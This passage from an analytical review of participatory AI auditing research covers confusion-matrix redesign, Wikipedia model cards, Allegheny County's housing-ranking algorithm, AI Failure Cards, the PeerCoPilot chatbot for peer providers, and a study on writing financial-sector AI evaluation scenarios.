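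The 2021 paper had also proposed software to help users test statistical hypotheses, so the disagreement is mainly about how much statistical evidence matters. Li, Kingsley and colleagues argue that a user-driven audit should not have to resemble a scientific test, and that outrage and community are part of its value. Their argument explains reasonably well how users get a company's attention, but it is less convincing about how anyone finds out the truth. Couples' stories about the Apple Card helped prompt an investigation, but they could not show whether the bank's algorithm discriminated, and critics thought the regulator's methods were too weak to show it either.

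Tools like IndieLabel also require people to have access to the system. Li, Kingsley and colleagues point out that the people most affected by software for housing assessment, child welfare or predictive policing often have no access to it and may not know it exists.

Finding harms is also work, and much of it falls to people the system has already hurt. The YouTubers who were losing income also spent time collecting keywords and publicising the problem. DeVos and colleagues suggest that people who have experienced racial bias may be the best at finding it. This is plausible, but it means asking them to look at more of it. Bias bounties at least offer a reward. The 2021 paper supports experimenting with them, but warns that they favour technical experts and that payment may weaken users' own reasons for taking part.

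Paying users would not give them any control over what happens next. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility without power. When they asked participants who should address the harms of generative AI, 49% named governments or regulators, 47% named AI companies and 12% named users. Practitioners told Deng and colleagues that companies' concerns about bad publicity, legal issues and privacy, and their pursuit of profit, made it harder to involve users in audits.

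## Workshops and evaluation methods for people affected by AI

### Tools for judging a model

Users can seldom tell how often an AI system makes mistakes. Its developers may well know, but they usually report the error rate in a form suited to other specialists. Shen, Haiyi Zhu and others have worked on ways to make such measurements clear to non-specialists.

A common form is the confusion matrix, a table for software that sorts cases into two classes. Its four cells compare the software's predictions with what really happened. If the software predicts whether defendants will commit another crime, two cells count correct predictions. A third counts people labelled high risk who did not re-offend (false positives), and the fourth counts people labelled low risk who did (false negatives).

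In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) first interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 to find out what non-experts found difficult. The terms confused people, and so did the layout, partly because they couldn't tell which direction to read it in. The researchers then ran an online experiment with 483 participants, using data on COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to predict re-offending. Different participants saw different versions, such as a matrix with the terms rewritten for the setting, a tree diagram, a bar chart or a flow chart. They answered questions that ranged from finding a number to comparing how the program treated two demographic groups.

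Rewriting the terms significantly improved understanding. "Labelled high risk but did not re-offend" is longer than "false positive" but describes what happened. Among the diagrams, flow charts helped people most in answering correctly, probably because they show where to start reading.

This advice is easy to follow, but a clear table can still use a poor measure. The COMPAS data treated people as re-offenders if the police arrested them within two years of their release. That leaves out crimes that led to no arrest and includes any arrests of innocent people. Redesigning the table would not reveal either problem.

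The next two tools were for groups. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried out their *Value Cards* teaching toolkit in class and reported that it helped students understand performance measures and negotiate between different people's interests. The other tool builds on the model card, a short document that describes what a trained model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it performed.

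In *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit* (2022), Shen, Wang and colleagues had members of the English and Dutch Wikipedias write model cards themselves. Wikipedia uses software that estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging, and someone has to choose the score at which it flags an edit. A lower threshold catches more damaging edits but also flags more good ones. Participants explored different thresholds, saw how they affected newcomers, experienced editors and anonymous editors, and then tried to agree on one. The researchers preferred discussion to a vote because it lets people explain their reasons and suggest options that weren't on the ballot.

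They found that the toolkit helped participants understand the trade-offs and reach informed decisions together. However, administrators usually set Wikipedia's threshold, so the participants were practicing a decision that others normally make. (The paper uses "false positive" for a damaging edit that gets through, whereas many readers would expect it to mean a good edit that the software flags.)

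### An algorithm that ranks people for housing

People who apply for public housing have even less say over the software that assesses them. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied a system that a US county had used for over two years to decide who should get housing first. They use a pseudonym for the system, the Housing Allocation Algorithm, and don't name the county, but the official reports they cite come from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh.

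The county's available housing could serve fewer than half of its homeless individuals and families. The county had been ranking applicants with a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had exchanged sex for money. Officials worried that people would answer inaccurately and that the questions would force them to relive traumatic experiences. The algorithm uses government records instead.

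When a county worker runs it, the software retrieves the applicant's records and estimates how likely three things are over the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, at least one mental health inpatient stay paid for by Medicaid, and at least one jail booking. It turns these estimates into a score from 1 to 10, which the worker uses to put the applicant on a waiting list. A revised questionnaire remains as a backup for when an applicant has too little data or a worker thinks the score is wrong.

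To discuss this with people who might have trouble reading or know nothing about AI, the researchers drew eight short comics, one for each part of the system's development. Each comic presented a design decision, such as which outcomes to predict, and left a panel blank for the participant's own idea. The researchers showed what the county had chosen only after the participant had filled in the panel. They met participants one at a time, for 108 minutes on average, and passed on anonymous comments from other groups so that an unhoused person could respond to a county worker without having to meet one. The 21 participants were four county workers, five staff of non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless.

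Many of their criticisms were about the three outcomes, which use contact with institutions as a proxy for harm. One county worker described a person who goes to the emergency room every week, then moves into a tent and stops going. The person's health has probably got worse, but the records show fewer visits. Other people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. A formerly homeless man said he had left a hospital in pain after staff searched him three times. A service provider suspected that the score measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people.

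Participants disagreed on some points. One service provider thought a system that ignored race could not be fair, while an unhoused African-American participant saw no reason to consider race. Some rejected the idea of ranking people for housing at all.

County workers also described cases in which they thought the score was plainly wrong. A man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years got a three. Workers could run the backup questionnaire or file a special request, but one said they were "really not supposed to" use the questionnaire. The questionnaire also had a weakness, since one unhoused participant said they got in because they were a good test taker.

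These accounts show convincingly how the score could miss someone in danger, but not how often it does or whether the old questionnaire missed more people. To find out, the county would have to compare outcomes for people each method ranked high and low. It would also need evidence from outside its own records, because people who avoid hospitals are missing from those records too.

The study is stronger evidence against the belief, which county workers reported among their colleagues, that people without AI expertise couldn't give useful feedback on the algorithm. Service providers had been able to discuss changes to the old questionnaire at least once a year, but said they lost that opportunity when the algorithm was introduced. After the study, some of them contacted the county to try to get the system improved.

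### AI Failure Cards

In *AI Failure Cards* (2024), Tang, Zhi and colleagues returned to the same algorithm after representatives of the local homeless community approached two of the researchers about its failures. Two service providers joined the team as co-authors and collected 45 cases in which people believed the algorithm had harmed someone. The team sorted these into seven types, including training data that do not match the people the system now assesses and the lack of a workable way to contest a decision. To protect the people involved, the team wrote a fictional story for each type.

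The method uses three sets of cards. Onboarding Cards explain how the algorithm works. Each Failure Card presents one of the stories in a four-panel comic, with a question about what could be done to help people in that situation. Mitigation Cards offer possible remedies to start the discussion, and the researchers added ideas from earlier groups to this set. The 22 participants were 11 people with experience of homelessness, eight frontline workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. Most took part in small workshops with others from the same group.

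One Failure Card is about "target-construct mismatch". The county wants to know how much danger a person faces without housing (the construct), but the software predicts emergency room visits, psychiatric stays and jail bookings (the target). In the story, Charlie avoids mental health services because of earlier violence in institutions. The software counts inpatient stays as a sign of vulnerability, so avoiding them lowers Charlie's score and chance of housing. The software could predict every hospital stay correctly and still rank Charlie too low.

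Participants recognised the story. One frontline worker said, "There are lots of Charlie[s]," and an unhoused participant added that many people stay away from emergency rooms because of the cost. To address this, a service provider suggested counting visits from street medicine teams, who treat people where they live, in the same way as hospital visits. The provider thought this was very feasible because the teams already keep records. But two participants in the earlier study had said that medical outreach and free clinics did not track people's records, so the county would first need to check what data exist.

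Others wanted written accounts included alongside the numbers, or a formal way for outreach and shelter workers to argue for someone with a low score. A policy advocate suggested that the county check in with applicants regularly, since their circumstances can change overnight, but an unhoused participant's caseworker had already complained of having far too many clients. Advocates also called for regular audits, and for impact assessments before an agency buys such a system.

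Workers had also developed ways to work around the algorithm. They brought up doubtful scores at case conferences, where staff from different services discuss individual applicants. A small group had written its own assessment sheet, with questions that might identify someone who had overdosed but never gone to an emergency room. One worker had learned to ask about domestic violence gradually, because some people said no at first and only later recognised what had happened to them as abuse.

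Tang and colleagues conclude that the cards improved participants' understanding of the failures, but they base this on what participants said in the sessions, not on tests before and afterwards. The cards also supplied a diagnosis and a first list of remedies, so participants' agreement with them is weak evidence that these seven failures are the most important. The concrete details participants added, such as the street medicine records, are more valuable because an agency could follow them up.

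Neither study reports that the county changed its algorithm. The researchers had chosen participants who lacked the power to change it, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they could do little about decisions made in private. The workshops produced specific, checkable criticisms, but the county did not have to act on them.

### From CommunityAI to PeerCoPilot

CommunityAI, the wider project behind the Failure Cards, began with seed funding from Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society. According to the project description in the Block Center's *Block Seed Fund Awards*, some failures of AI in social services happened because developers built and evaluated their systems in isolation from the people the systems were meant to serve. The project also aimed to educate people about AI. The team found that even social workers who used AI tools daily often knew little about how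 the tools worked, according to the Block Center's *Empowering Communities through AI Literacy*. Shen now gives lectures and workshops on the cards, and social work students at the University of Pittsburgh are learning to involve communities in AI development.

The researchers then expanded the project beyond Pittsburgh with a grant from the National Science Foundation's Civic Innovation Challenge. One new partner was Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey (CSPNJ), a mental health organisation whose "peer providers" draw on their own experience of mental illness or addiction to support others. After criticising an existing system, the researchers began building a new one with CSPNJ.

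*PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, a chatbot that helps peer providers during sessions. The provider types in a person's situation, and the chatbot suggests goals, local services and further questions to ask. The services come from a database of more than 1,300 that CSPNJ's peer providers have vetted. For government benefits, a language model picks out facts such as age and income, and then formulas that the team wrote from the official rules calculate whether the person is likely to qualify. This gives the model fewer chances to invent an answer, but someone has to update the formulas when the rules change.

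This is closer to what some participants in the homelessness studies had asked for. They wanted computers to connect people with many kinds of help, even when no housing was available.

Nine peer providers and six service users tried PeerCoPilot and a plain version of GPT-4o mini, the model it was built on, without knowing which was which. All nine providers said they would use PeerCoPilot, and six preferred it for setting goals and for suggesting questions. Four providers preferred its service recommendations, while one preferred the plain model's. The service users also liked PeerCoPilot but tended to prefer the plain model, which gave them less to read. Some service users needed a translator, so the researchers warn against generalising from that comparison.

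The team also examined the services that each version recommended in two invented cases, one about physical therapy and one about permanent housing.

| Measure | PeerCoPilot | Plain GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave contact details | 100% | 56% |
| Gave a bad link | 0% | 11% |
| Service already vetted by CSPNJ | 92% | 48% |
| How specific the service was to the case | 4.5 out of 5 | 3.4 out of 5 |
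| Usefulness, physical therapy case | 4.5 out of 5 | 4.1 out of 5 |
| Usefulness, housing case | 3.7 out of 5 | 4.4 out of 5 |

PeerCoPilot searches a database of vetted services, so its high share of vetted services is hardly surprising. Expert peer providers' ratings of usefulness are a better test, and they favored each of the two versions in some cases. Mo and colleagues explain that the database contained less about housing than about health. Using a database of vetted services is a good safeguard, but the database can leave out the service a person needs.

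In a further trial, three peer providers wrote wellness plans with and without the chatbot. They took 9 minutes 25 seconds with it and 10 minutes 20 seconds without it, but the difference is too small to mean much with three people. When the paper was written, five to ten peer providers were using PeerCoPilot at an organisation that serves more than 10,000 people. These evaluations do not measure whether anyone found a home, received a benefit or felt better. GPT-4o mini is also old by now, so the comparison with it is weak evidence of how PeerCoPilot would do against a current chatbot.

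### Test scenarios and red teaming

Shen's recent work also includes larger-scale evaluation through the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Center (AIMSEC), Carnegie Mellon's joint centre with NIST. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) address the problem that two evaluations may test situations too different for their results to be compared. They want evaluators to explain where their test scenarios come from, and propose a repeatable way of writing them.

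They began with a worksheet that asks what an AI system is for, who uses it, what good and bad effects to expect and how to measure success. It has separate spaces for direct users, such as a loan officer, and indirect users, such as the people applying for loans. The researchers discussed it with 17 experts from US financial services, including some from the country's largest institutions. The experts described six uses:

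- defending against cyberattacks
- helping software developers
- bringing together information on financial crime
- filing reports of suspicious activity
- writing credit memos
- supporting call centre staff

Next, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to expand the six uses into 107 scenarios. The model first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then the users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally a story and an objective for the red team. The team reviewed the output of each step before starting the next, which should keep unrealistic ideas from being developed into detailed but useless tests. Two researchers also checked all the scenarios by hand.

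The Failure Cards started from 45 accounts of harm that community members had gathered. This study's starting material came from the industry, and a language model filled in the risks using a NIST list as a guide. All six uses were internal, perhaps because the experts considered customer-facing uses riskier or were reluctant to discuss them. But internal software can still harm customers, for example if it helps a bank wrongly mark a payment as suspicious. The worksheet includes such customers as indirect users, but the 17 experts could only guess what those customers would say. Interviews with people whose accounts a bank had wrongly flagged would be an obvious addition.

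Choong and colleagues wrote a set of questions for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, including whether it leaves out any perspectives, but had not yet formally tested the questions with experts. They also point out that banks struggle to link a suspicious activity report to what law enforcement eventually does. An evaluator may therefore have to measure whatever is available, such as the number of reports or the time they take. The county faced a similar difficulty when it used hospital and jail records as a proxy for danger.

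Software can write and run many red-teaming tests, which raises the question of what people should do. Shen has been studying the people who do red teaming since her Microsoft fellowship. AIMSEC lists a 2026 CHI conference contribution by Alice Qian, Chandhiramowuli, Laura Dabbish and Shen on human expertise in red teaming and "scalable evaluation". The homelessness studies suggest one reason to keep people with direct experience involved. An automated test could check thousands of the county's scores against its hospital records without revealing that some of the people in most danger avoid hospitals.

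Shen is collaborating on a Block Center project, led by the privacy and security researcher Lorrie Cranor, to design safety labels that tell people about the risks and limits of generative AI applications.

### Shen's stated views

In an undated interview with the Block Center for Technology and Society, Shen said that her group wanted the people most affected by AI systems to "participate directly in their design and deployment". She described a gap between the researchers who build tools for social services and the communities that live with the results. She also stressed trust, since people are unlikely to work closely with researchers they see as outsiders. She encouraged students to combine technical work with policy and community engagement because technology often changes faster than institutions can adapt.

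The interview is about social services. It does not cover catastrophic AI risk or regulation, and her emphasis on present harms does not show what she thinks about either. Some of her joint papers do make recommendations to governments. Tang and colleagues urge policymakers to consult affected communities before buying an AI system, and to ask them whether it is needed at all.
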